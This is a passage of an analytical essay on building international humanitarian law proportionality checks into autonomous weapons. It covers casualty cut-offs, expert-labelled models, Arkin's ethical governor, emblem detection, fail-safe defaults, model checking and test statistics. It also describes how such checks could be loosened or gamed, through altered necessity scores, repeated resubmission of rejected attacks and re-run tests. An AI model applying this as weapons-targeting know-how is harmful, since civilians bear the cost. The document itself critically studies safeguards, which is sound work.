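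An autonomous weapon cannot refer the decision to a superior. If a programmer copies the cut-off into it, "ask a superior above 30" can easily become "fire at 30 or below", which turns a rule about authority into a permission to kill. It is safer to treat the cut-off as an additional limit, so that the weapon does not fire above it and still applies the proportionality test at or below it.

Even a cut-off of zero needs interpretation. All three attacks on the launcher have an expected number of deaths above zero, so all three exceed the cut-off. But if the program rounds to whole people, waiting and using the smaller munition both count as zero deaths, and only the immediate attack exceeds it.

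The most disputed recent limits are those attributed to the Israeli army. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, software that marks people as suspected fighters. Unnamed intelligence officers told them that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. On this account, people set these limits, not the software.

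The army denied it and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence rather than a list of people to attack. It also said that it assesses the advantage and expected harm of each strike, and does not carry out strikes that would cause excessive harm.

The two sides disagree about the facts and describe different practices. One is a standing limit for each rank, which fixes k × V in advance for everyone of that rank, including a junior member who is about to fire a rocket and one who has not left home for a month. The other is an individual assessment, which lets V differ between those two members. A standing limit of 15 applied to 1,000 people would also authorise up to 15,000 civilian deaths without anyone having judged whether the advantage justified that total.

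### Weights and labelled examples

A designer can instead calculate the values from more specific ones. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for software that advises commanders. Its weighting model compares the harm and advantage expected from an attack. Zurek and colleagues later wrote that the model calculates military advantage, for example, from values including ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activities.

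Suppose an action's value is a weighted sum of its scores for disruption and ground gained. Destroying the launcher scores 9 for disruption and 0 for ground, while taking a hill scores 2 and 8. If both weights are 0.5, destroying the launcher is worth 4.5 and taking the hill 5. If the weights are 0.7 for disruption and 0.3 for ground, the values are 6.3 and 3.8. A commander who disagrees with the result can point to the weight that caused it, which is impossible when the program contains only "launcher = 10".

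A weighted sum can count the same benefit twice. This happens if someone adds "own troops protected" to the list and the launcher scores highly on it because its fire endangers troops. On the civilian side, a weighted sum lets low harm of one kind offset high harm of another. Suppose lives, health and property each score from 0 to 100 and have equal weights. A strike that reduces only the score for lives, to 40, has an average of 80, the same as a strike that kills nobody and reduces only the score for property to 40.

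The alternative is to learn the values from results that people have scored by hand, as Kwik and colleagues suggest. One reason to do this, given by Zurek and colleagues, is that commanders probably could not say how much weight they gave to each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured, but the weights might emerge from many cases.

Averaging officers' judgments may produce a view that hardly anyone holds. If three officers value the launcher at 4, 10 and 16, the average is 10, and the trained program no longer shows that they disagreed. Keeping the three scores separate is more informative. With k = 0.05, waiting passes the proportionality test on all three scores, the smaller munition passes on two, and the immediate attack fails on all three.

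Examples of decisions are also difficult to learn from. Suppose a commander has approved strikes with ratios of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 but rejected one of 0.09. No threshold k reproduces these decisions. The commander may have been inconsistent, or may have rejected the strike because it would have hit a road on the day of a funeral, which the data did not record. A program that treats the rejection as noise will learn to approve strikes like the one the commander rejected.

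### Tables of expert verdicts

Clara Maathuis, a computer scientist at the Open University of the Netherlands, asks experts to judge whether attacks are proportionate instead of asking them for weights. An earlier paper, *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, grouped military, technical and socio-ethical factors in a Bayesian belief network, which links factors by probabilities. Three papers from 2026 describe an attack more simply, by its levels of civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage (each low, medium or high) and by whether it damages civilian objects. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, and a table based on experts' rules labels each one proportionate or disproportionate.

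There are two versions of the table, whose totals appear in the paper by Maathuis, in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*:

| Harm included | Proportionate | Disproportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical only | 34 | 20 |
| Physical and psychological | 30 | 24 |

Including psychological harm therefore moved a net four combinations, 7.4% of the table, to the stricter label. Whether fear and trauma count as "injury to civilians" is a legal question that a designer could easily overlook, but the answer changes at least four verdicts in this table.

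The paper then simulates 100 decisions and finds that 37.0% are disproportionate in the first version and 44.4% in the second. These are the proportions in the two tables, 20/54 and 24/54. The simulation draws combinations at random and looks them up, so it can only reproduce those proportions, apart from chance variation. The statistical tests confirm that the two tables differ, which counting had already shown, but they do not show which table is right.

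Its description of the model also wrongly lists higher military advantage among the factors that push a verdict towards "disproportionate", the same reversal as in the formula printed by Zurek and colleagues. The table has so few combinations that a programmer could run the monotonicity test on all 135 pairs of rows that differ by one step in one feature.

The second paper, Maathuis's *Artificial Immune System for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trains a program to recognise the disproportionate combinations. The program imitates the immune system, treating these combinations as germs and a population of detectors as antibodies. Clonal selection copies the most successful detectors with small random changes, and negative selection discards detectors that react to proportionate combinations.

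| Method | Harm included | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonal selection, 20 generations | Physical only | about 22% | about 38% |
| Clonal selection, 20 generations | Physical and psychological | about 50% | about 20% |
| Negative selection, 50 detectors | Physical only | 70% | 12% |
| Negative selection, 50 detectors | Physical and psychological | 90% | 6% |

A detection rate of 90% means that the detectors recognised 90% of the combinations labelled disproportionate in the table. A program that stored the 54 rows would score 100% with no false alarms. The rate does not show how accurately the detectors would judge attacks, since the labels may be wrong, other experts might have chosen different ones, and an officer might not be able to tell "medium" injury from "high" in a real strike. Maathuis leaves tests against historical engagements to future work.

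The paper scores each version against its own table, so the higher rates in the second version do not mean that including psychological harm makes the assessment more accurate. The figures also need some caution. The paper reports that under negative selection, two detectors differ on an average of 3.42 to 3.72 features, but with four features, the levels it uses and 30 or more detectors, that average cannot exceed about 2.6.

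The third model, in Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, places 2,500 verdicts on a grid and changes each one to match the majority of its eight neighbours. This might describe how habits spread among units, but it would be wrong as a legal test, because an attack does not become proportionate when neighbouring units approve their own attacks. The paper's text and table also disagree. For physical harm only, the share of proportionate verdicts falls to 2.2% in the text but ends at about 94% in the table.

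None of the versions could help much with the launcher. Expected deaths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 might all count as "low", and the lowest level includes both a small risk and no risk. If injuries and advantage also fell into the same levels, all three attacks would have the same verdict in the table.

### How far experts agree

Expert labels are reliable only to the extent that experts agree. The philosopher Daniel Statman, quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute, says that everyone recognises the intentional killing of civilians as murder, but that it is less clear how to judge an army that attacks a military target and foresees civilian deaths.

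*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how people make this second kind of decision by comparing legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries, and laypeople. The study assessed the reliability of the decisions by whether the experts' answers converged, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and withstood common biases.

In *Unreliable Protection*, experts and officers did well on the second criterion, but laypeople did not. However, neither the experts nor the officers reached a reasonable level of agreement, and the study concludes that this casts doubt on the protection civilians receive even when the warring parties try to comply.

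These two results are compatible. Three officers could have limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15 for the launcher. Each would accept fewer deaths when the target matters less and prefer a precaution that saves lives and has no drawback, so all three would respond to the right factors. But the first would reject every attack, the second would reject one, and the third would reject none.

For a designer, the lack of convergence is a bigger problem than ordinary error. If experts' answers were scattered around a correct value of k, surveying more experts would bring the average closer to it, but if the experts hold different values, a larger survey only measures their disagreement more exactly. The result also weakens critics' comparison of machines with human commanders, since a human verdict depends heavily on which commander makes it.

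### The objection to numbers

Taylor Woodcock, who helped develop the weighting model, later examined how such software affects legal reasoning. According to the Asser Institute (2023), she concluded that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. Her conclusion builds on questions the 2022 paper had already raised about explainability and the standard of the reasonable commander.

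Dorsey makes the broader case in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, beginning with Vietnam, where American forces used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score how well they controlled the countryside. People manipulated the data, and the scores did not capture what was happening in the villages. Dorsey sees the same mistaken belief, that whatever cannot be measured does not matter, in collateral damage estimates, casualty cut-offs and now AI.

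Dorsey argues that a numerical test leaves out displacement, lost livelihoods and mental harm because they are difficult to count. A cut-off can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander who starts from a cut-off of 20 may come to think of 19 deaths as normal, and if staff reuse the figure in later planning, the accepted level can creep upwards. Dorsey also fears that a force with an allowance of civilian deaths may ask whether a strike fits within it before asking how to avoid the deaths, which reverses the order of the legal duties. Finally, commanders who keep accepting a program's recommendations may lose the skill to judge without it. Dorsey compares them to doctors who became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI.

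Gunneflo and Noll argue in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that proportionality and AI suit each other all too well, because both rest on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. On this view, keeping a human in charge would not remove the problem, since the human would do the same kind of weighing.

Dorsey writes mainly about software that advises commanders, and some of the claims apply more fully to autonomous weapons than others. Nobody reads an estimate at the moment such a weapon fires, so the estimate cannot anchor a commander's judgment then. The danger comes earlier, when a commander activates the weapon in a crowded district because its proportionality module has a good score. The claim about omission applies fully, because a machine cannot detect that something is missing from its own formula. In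 the example with injuries, leaving out one kind of harm was enough to reverse a verdict.

One answer is that the numbers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A commander who approves the immediate attack has accepted one expected death for a 0.9 chance of destroying a launcher. A written record lets a lawyer ask why the same commander refused a similar strike last week. This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for a fixed k, because approving one strike does not commit the commander to approving every other strike with the same ratio.

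### Rejecting only what every reasonable limit rejects

A more modest defence relies on the range of answers that the law accepts from reasonable commanders. Henderson and Reece, whose study Dorsey draws on, call this standard "objective but qualified". Under this standard, a machine would not need the correct k. It could reject only those attacks that are disproportionate under every reasonable value of k, and so enforce the part of the rule on which people agree.

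Suppose reasonable limits run from 0.02 to 0.15. All three attacks on the launcher have ratios below 0.15, so the machine's proportionality test rejects none of them. It would allow an attack with one expected death even though an attack an hour later would cause 0.1 expected deaths. The outcome then depends on precautions and on how the program ranks the remaining attacks.

The cautious version permits an attack only if it falls within every reasonable limit. With a lowest limit of 0.02, it permits waiting and rules out the other two attacks, which seems sensible but depends on everyone valuing the launcher at 10. If reasonable values run from 5 to 15, the acceptable number of deaths per launcher runs from 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to 0.15 × 15 = 2.25. The three attacks cause 0.17, 0.43 and 1.11 deaths per launcher destroyed, so each is acceptable under some reasonable judgments but not others. The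 machine must therefore either permit all three or never fire at the launcher.

The permissive filter catches extreme cases. An attack with a 0.9 chance of success and 5 expected deaths would cause about 5.6 deaths per launcher, well above the limit of 2.25, and the machine would refuse it whatever the commander wanted. This is useful, especially if a tired operator has entered the wrong munition, but it is far from enough to show that the machine complies with the proportionality rule.

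Someone also has to decide whose opinions set the ends of the range, so the value judgement moves from choosing k to choosing whose opinions count. If nine officers give limits between 0.01 and 0.05 and a tenth gives 0.15, the tenth alone sets the upper end. Excluding that officer as unreasonable would lower it to 0.05, and the immediate attack would fail the proportionality check if the launcher is worth 10. The disagreement that De Wijze and colleagues found suggests that real ranges will be wide.

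Dorsey would rather train commanders to reason by analogy with past cases than to apply thresholds. A programmer can implement a limited form of this without setting an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. The machine accepts an attack if reviewers have accepted a similar one that caused at least as much harm for no more advantage. It rejects an attack if they have rejected a similar one that caused no more harm for at least as much advantage. In all other cases it gives no answer.

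Suppose reviewers have already judged two attacks on launchers in similar circumstances. They accepted one with a 0.6 chance of success and 0.2 expected deaths, and rejected one with a 0.9 chance of success and 0.8 expected deaths. Waiting an hour before attacking gives the same chance of success as the accepted attack with fewer expected deaths, so the machine accepts it. Attacking immediately gives the same chance of success as the rejected attack with more expected deaths, so the machine rejects it. The smaller munition offers more advantage and causes more harm than the accepted attack, but less of both than the rejected one. The machine neither accepts nor rejects this option, so an autonomous weapon should not use it.

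This handles the launcher better than either version of the range, and nobody had to assign the launcher a value. But it needs a large collection of decided cases, and armed forces seldom publish the strikes they refused. Reviewers who disagree as much as the experts did will also produce contradictions, such as accepting one attack and rejecting another that does less harm for more advantage. A program can find every such pair before the weapon enters service, but the reviewers would have to settle which of the two decisions was wrong.

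## Building the checks into a controller and proving what it does

The checks for discrimination, humanity and proportionality are useful only if a program runs them in the right order and can stop the weapon from firing. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built such a program, the "ethical governor", for a simulated drone. It is probably the most complete published prototype, and it has shaped much of the later argument. *Robots and respect*, a survey of the ethics of autonomous weapons, traces two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics.

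### The ethical governor

Arkin's governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed, sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the software proposes lethal force, the governor allows the attack, blocks it, or changes the weapon or the point of release.

It stores each rule as a record. This one comes from the prototype:

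| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetNearCulturalLandmark |

The program evaluates the logical form, and people can read the descriptions to find out why the governor blocked an attack. Another field gives each rule's class, such as discrimination or proportionality.

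Prohibitions based on the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing one requires "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement, a military's orders about when to use force, change with each mission. They can add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside a certain area, but they also impose obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

The governor asks four questions in order:

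1. Has the machine identified the target with enough confidence?
2. Is every active prohibition false?
3. Is at least one active obligation true?
4. Is there a weapon and a release position that would hit the target, violate no prohibition and keep collateral damage within the limit?

If any answer is no, the drone does not fire. The third question has no counterpart in IHL, which never requires an attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a lethal action should be obligatory as well as permissible, because this makes it clearer who is responsible. Before each mission, the operator must read every obligation and tick a box to accept it. The requirement also means that the drone can't attack anything if the obligations fail to load. A missing list of prohibitions, by contrast, would remove protection from every site on it, as the missing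 no-strike list did at Kunduz.

For the fourth question, the governor uses a table that relates the military necessity of attacking a target to the collateral damage it may cause:

| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in a simulation. A drone flies over an area with two zones where it may attack, and its ordinary software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies. The enemy units are small, so their military necessity is only 2.

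In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a permitted zone, and the drone has identified them with confidence. But the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the record above is true. The governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.

In the second, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy violates no prohibition in itself, and the order to engage convoys supplies the obligation to attack. The governor then searches for a release position. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects. It also rejects positions that would damage the flats, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance.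 It permits the attack from a position that spares both buildings, although the blast may kill the people in the taxi.

### What the demonstration leaves out

Arkin's group assumed that sensors could identify targets accurately and attach a measure of certainty to each, and called this a major assumption. The governor compares that certainty with a threshold set before the mission. Misleading base rates and repeated sensor errors would therefore distort the certainty value before the governor makes its first check.

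The governor blocked the attack on the cemetery because the target was near cultural property, which is a doubtful reason. IHL protects the property itself and limits incidental damage to it through the proportionality rule, but it does not prohibit every attack nearby. A distance test is easier to program, but it would forbid a precise strike on a lone tank 200 metres from a museum, and an enemy who knew about the test could park there deliberately. The test also protected any civilian mourners only by accident. If the fighters had held the funeral in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and only the collateral damage limit would have protected any relatives beside them.

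Arkin's group said that the limits on collateral damage were hypothetical. The table passes the monotonicity test, since the tolerated damage never falls as necessity rises. But its last row permits "high" damage, a category with no upper limit, and the proportionality rule does not allow unlimited harm, whatever the target. The boundaries between the categories matter just as much. At a necessity of 2 the drone may cause only "low" damage, so the program must have counted the possible deaths of the taxi's occupants as low.

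The search can also overlook safer attacks. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds that weapon's least harmful release position, and tries a less effective weapon only if the damage is still too high. In the earlier rocket launcher example, if one expected death counted as tolerable, the governor would choose the large munition and never examine the smaller one, which would cause 0.3 expected deaths. Because the search covers only weapons and positions, the drone also cannot wait for the taxi to drive away.

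The program compares positions by estimating "carnage" from damage to buildings and from civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. The weights given to these matter a great deal, because a program that simply added up the casualties would choose an attack that kills six fighters and two civilians over one that kills ten fighters.

In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the logic in this kind of work doesn't have to be deep, because the material is explicit in many cases. That is true of a rule against attacking hospitals, but much less true of the limit that determines what happens to the taxi.

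The prototype still has an advantage over a single program that both plans and judges. Engineers can add the governor to a drone whose planning software they don't fully trust, and a lawyer can read the governor's rules without understanding that software.

### Who controls the governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias attacked the whole idea in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). He calls the metaphor of a governor "dangerously misleading", partly because it overlooks a clash of interests that Watt's device did not involve. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army that fits a governor to a weapon may lose a battle because of it, and the people who benefit are mostly on the other side. In a 2012 interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias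 said that autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

In the convoy scenario, no rule specifically prohibited hitting the flats, which were safe only because the convoy had a low necessity score. If a commander changed only that score, from 2 to 5, the table would allow "high" damage. The drone could then choose a position that hit the flats, even though all the rules based on the laws of war were still in place.

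Arkin had already proposed some safeguards, including the two-key permission that protects the permanent rules. Arkin and colleagues also hold that a robot must never set aside the laws of war by itself. They would let a human override those laws if a catastrophe were imminent, but only after a warning and an explicit acceptance of responsibility.

They also answer Matthias's earlier argument that it is unjust to blame an operator for a machine whose learning makes it unpredictable. Their design keeps neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components. Only the written rules in those components can change, and the operator sees an explanation of any changes before the next mission. This is a reasonable answer to unpredictability, but it doesn't remove the clash of interests, because readable rules are usually easy to loosen.

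Matthias's objection applies to human restraint too. Armies train their own soldiers and employ their own lawyers, who also sometimes hinder victory. So the objection does not show that a governor is worse than the alternatives, but it is a good reason to let people outside the operation control the rules and the necessity scores, and to keep a record they can inspect.

### Enforcing only the clearest prohibitions

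Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a more modest design that they call "minimally-just" autonomy. It would use artificial intelligence to avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender, without having to decide whether an attack is lawful overall. Galliott argues that fears about speculative future AI have held back such improvements to weapons already in use.

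The design needs no score for military necessity, no table of tolerable damage and no weights for different kinds of harm, which are the hardest parts of the governor. It can work on a missile that a human has aimed as well as on an autonomous weapon. Its mistakes also tend to be less dangerous. If it wrongly detects a red cross, the attacker loses an opportunity, but the error kills no civilians unless the attack would have protected them.

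The tradeoff is that the system does not protect most civilians. A family at home displays no symbol, appears on no list of protected sites and has no reason to surrender. Suppose a force plans 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would mistakenly hit people or places that nobody may attack. If 8 of those 20 have a symbol, a listing or a signal that the system could detect, and it detects 90% of them, it prevents about 7 of the 20 mistakes. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the other 980 attacks, the force loses about 10 lawful attacks. The system still seems well worth having, but about 13 of the 20 mistakes would still happen, and it would not prevent excessive harm to people near a lawful target.

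The protective emblem is also a weak point. According to *A next generation protective emblem*, its visibility has not kept pace with weapons technology. A red cross painted on a roof may not appear in an infrared image. If soldiers paint the emblem on ammunition lorries, the system will treat those as protected too, unless someone overrides it.

The greater danger is that people will treat the absence of a symbol as permission. A minimally-just system is a last check on an attack that someone else has already found lawful. If an autonomous weapon had no other check, it would attack any unmarked building that matched its target profile. The governor and the minimal design therefore suit different purposes. A cautious designer could place the minimal checks after a fuller set of tests, with separate sensors and data.

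### When no action passes

If every candidate attack fails the tests, the safe default is usually not to attack. Arkin's governor blocks the shot, reports the reason so the planning software can look for an alternative, and lets the drone continue its mission. The default needs as careful a design as the tests, because it can also fail.

One problem is what happens if the checking program itself stops working. If the weapon fires unless it receives a veto, a crash permits every attack. If it fires only after receiving an approval, a crash prevents every attack. Arkin's prototype uses messages of both kinds, so a designer would have to specify what happens when neither arrives. A better constraint is:

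- Permitted(s, fire at x) → the governor approved this attack on x within the last half second

The time limit also prevents the weapon from using an approval that it received before the target raised his hands.

After launch, doing nothing may be the worst choice. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives a civilian example. An unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. An aircraft with people on board is crossing ahead, a member of the airport staff is on the right, and there are runway lights on both sides. Software that only rejected harmful plans would let the unmanned aircraft roll straight on towards the other aircraft. Dennis and colleagues' software turns left instead, risking damage to the lights and its own aircraft. Similarly, a missile that detects children beside its target needs somewhere else to go. Someone has to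 find that place before launch, because there may be none within reach by the time the missile needs it.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths when the weapon protects people. If a ship's gun does not fire at an incoming missile because it cannot rule out an airliner, the crew may die. Holding fire may still be the right default, but the designers should decide this in advance, with figures for both wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire.

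A planner can also defeat the default through repeated attempts. Suppose the tests approve 1% of unlawful attacks, and their errors are independent. If the planner responds to each refusal by proposing a slightly different unlawful attack on the same target, the chance that at least one of 100 proposals passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The governor should therefore record the reason for each refusal. If it refused because the target is a hospital, only new evidence about the building, not a new release position, should reopen the question.

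### Searching every possible run

Engineers could test a controller ten thousand times and still miss a sequence of events that makes it fire when it should not. Model checking instead searches all of a system's possible runs. A program called a model checker either confirms that a property holds in every run or produces a run that violates it. For the lift described earlier, the checker would start at floor 1, try every action and every outside event, such as someone blocking the doorway, and do the same from each new state until no new ones appeared. The lift has at most 18 states, so the search would be very quick.

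Classic model checking searches a simplified model of the software, which may differ from the actual program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) contrasts this with program model checking, which covers all runs of the program itself. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is one tool for this, and it checks programs that make decisions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The checking happens before the program is used, so it does not slow the program down.

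Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the software of their unmanned aircraft. Arkin's governor blocks forbidden actions, but their software ranks the available plans and chooses the least bad one when every plan risks breaking a rule. In the case they verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a turn to the right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. A planning program then offers three alternatives:

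| Plan | Rules it may break, with the severity of each |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ1: turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Return to base | φ4: do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | φ2: the 500-foot low-flying rule (2); φ3: do not collide with objects on the ground (3); φ4 (4) |

The software first tries a left turn. If that fails, it returns to base rather than making an emergency landing, because both options carry the same most serious risk but the landing adds two others.

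One of the properties they proved is, in words: whenever the software believes that its chosen plan breaks the turn-right rule, it also believes that every other untried plan breaks that rule or one at least as serious. In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, this becomes:

□(B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]))

The box □ means "at every moment from now on", and B means "the software believes". Each of the other three rules has a similar property. During the search, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so the proof covers every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check, and the search covered 54 states.

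These four properties would catch a program that returned to base without first trying the left turn. But they would not catch one that chose the emergency landing before the return to base, since both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the software always makes the best choice. A proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, so a reader has to check what they leave out.

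A proof of what a program never does can also hold for a useless program, since a weapon that never fires satisfies every prohibition. Designers therefore also need to prove some properties about what the program eventually does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives an example of such a property, that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

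### Beliefs, facts and policies

The letter B is the main limit on what the proof establishes. Compare two properties of a weapon:

- □(Fire(x) → B Lawful(x))
- □(Fire(x) → Lawful(x))

A model checker that has only the program can prove that the weapon fires only at targets it classifies as lawful. The law is concerned with whether the targets are actually lawful, although it judges an attacker by the information reasonably available. If the weapon's database lists a school as a barracks, the weapon can fire at the school without violating the proven property. Dennis and colleagues likewise relied on the planning program to report which rules each plan might break. If the planning program had failed to report that turning left would cross the path of a third aircraft, their software would have chosen that plan and the proof would still have been valid.

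The position of a "not" decides how the weapon treats missing information:

- □(Fire(x) → B ¬HorsDeCombat(x))
- □(Fire(x) → ¬B HorsDeCombat(x))

If smoke hides a soldier and the weapon has no belief about him either way, the first property forbids the shot and the second allows it. The aircraft software has a default of the weaker kind, because it concludes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed.

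A program can also follow the wrong policy perfectly. The text of *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the most serious violation in the brake-failure example, but the printed code lists the severities in reverse, presumably because of a printing error. A program that used the printed list would let its aircraft roll straight towards the manned one, because it would treat that collision as the least serious outcome. If the engineers derived the properties to be checked from the same list, the model checker would confirm that the program had obeyed its policy.

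To catch such an error, someone has to compare the policy with a standard outside the program. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. For a weapon, military lawyers could take the ethicist's place. They would first need to understand the properties, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating temporal logic into ordinary language for people without training in formal methods.

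The aircraft policy would need other changes before anyone used it in a weapon. It records only whether a plan breaks a rule, not how badly or how probably. A plan that might injure one person and a plan that would certainly kill fifty both break the rule against harming people, so the software would treat them as equal if they broke no other rule.

The number of states also limits the method. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double it, so 20 more facts could turn 54 states into about 57 million. Searching them at the original speed would take about nine months. Modern computers are faster and part of the original time may have been overhead, but a city block has far more than 20 relevant facts. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method scales. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) still uses the example of an unmanned aircraft that runs low on fuel, along with examples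 of a smart home and a person approaching a hazard.

No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, however much computing power is available. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use mathematical logic and thought experiments to explore what such limits mean for moral machines, including autonomous weapons. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the part of the software that approves attacks small, with a finite number of states, which is another argument for a separate governor.

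### Learned components and machine-readable orders

A modern weapon would probably use neural networks to recognise objects, and nobody can check every image a camera might produce. But a model checker can treat the network's output as an outside event and explore both "surrender" and "no surrender" each time. It can then prove that the weapon never fires while the output is "surrender". If the network misses 8 of 20 surrendering soldiers, the weapon may still attack those eight, and only statistical testing can estimate how often this would happen.

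The same division works for planning. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the aircraft software was meant for exceptional situations, in which a system may need planning or learning methods that are inherently difficult to verify. Those methods propose plans, and a smaller program that engineers can verify chooses among them. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends more generally that components that reason with explicit symbols make the high-level decisions, so that engineers can check the choices. The 2026 architecture for hazardous environments follows this advice.

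*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that planners write a military order in the usual format and attach machine-readable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. The paper describes a fictional search-and-rescue drone that flies in mountains where its radio link is likely to fail. A chip in the drone stores four clauses and tests every manoeuvre against them, with or without contact. If the link stays down, the drone's authority lapses at the limits set in the mission plan.

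For a weapon, those limits would cover the area, the period and the types of target. This usefully extends the safe default, because the weapon has to stop after a certain time even if no test fails. But a commander can recall it sooner only once the link returns. For some types of attack, the proposal would also require separate approval from several officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise force alone.

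The proposal remains untested. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and list a formal specification and empirical validation among the open questions. Conditions about place and time suit clauses of this kind well, but a clause that forbids "excessive" harm would still need numbers or examples to define the term.

They would also have the machine reject intelligence if its origin or digital fingerprint fails a check. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record was correct or is still up to date. The outdated entry for the school in Minab could have passed. Their rule about learning is more helpful. It would cancel the machine's authority to act after an unauthorised software update. A designer who relies on model checking needs the same rule, because a proof about one version of a program does not carry over to the next.

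## Testing, legal review and limits on use

A proof about a controller cannot show how often the weapon's cameras and recognition software will be wrong. Whoever decides whether to field the weapon has to estimate that from tests. Lawyers then have to judge whether anyone could lawfully use a weapon with that error rate, and under what conditions.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers put a weapon through 300 staged scenes and it never attacks anything it shouldn't. If the chance of a wrongful attack is p in every scene, and the scenes are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is about 5%. A weapon that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass at most about one time in twenty, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n when n is large:

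| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the weapon fails once, the testers need 473 trials rather than 300 to keep the limit at 1%.

Showing that an error rate is below a low limit takes many tests. In the earlier example of an area with few military objects, the recognition software could wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of civilian objects if 95% of its flags were to be correct. To show that it meets this standard, testers would have to present it with about 3,000 different civilian objects and see no false alarms.

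The objects have to be different because repeated trials of the same object add little information. If the 300 scenes show the same ten lorries from 30 angles, and the software tends to misread a lorry from every angle or from none, the testers have in effect about ten trials and a limit of 26%. The same limit applies if soldiers surrender in only 10 of the 300 scenes, so a weapon that attacks a quarter of the people who surrender could still get through the test without an error.

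Test results also depend on the mix of scenes. Suppose a weapon fails in 0.1% of scenes on open roads and 5% of scenes in crowded markets. It has about a one in six chance of getting through a test of 270 road scenes and 30 market scenes without failing. If a force then uses it where 90% of scenes are crowded markets, it will fail about 4.5% of the time, although the test suggested a rate below 1%. Testers should therefore report a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each type of scene. In this example, the limit for markets would have been 9.5%, too high to rule out frequent failures there.

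Developers can also get a clean test record by repeating the tests until the weapon passes. A weapon with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developers make a trivial change after each failed attempt and start the trials again, they have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed attempts too.

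A simulator can run a million scenes overnight, but any limit derived from those runs applies only to the simulator. If its surrendering soldiers always raise both hands, the runs can't show what the weapon would do when a surrendering soldier can raise only one. Testers can check the simulator by staging a sample of its scenes with real vehicles and actors and comparing the results.

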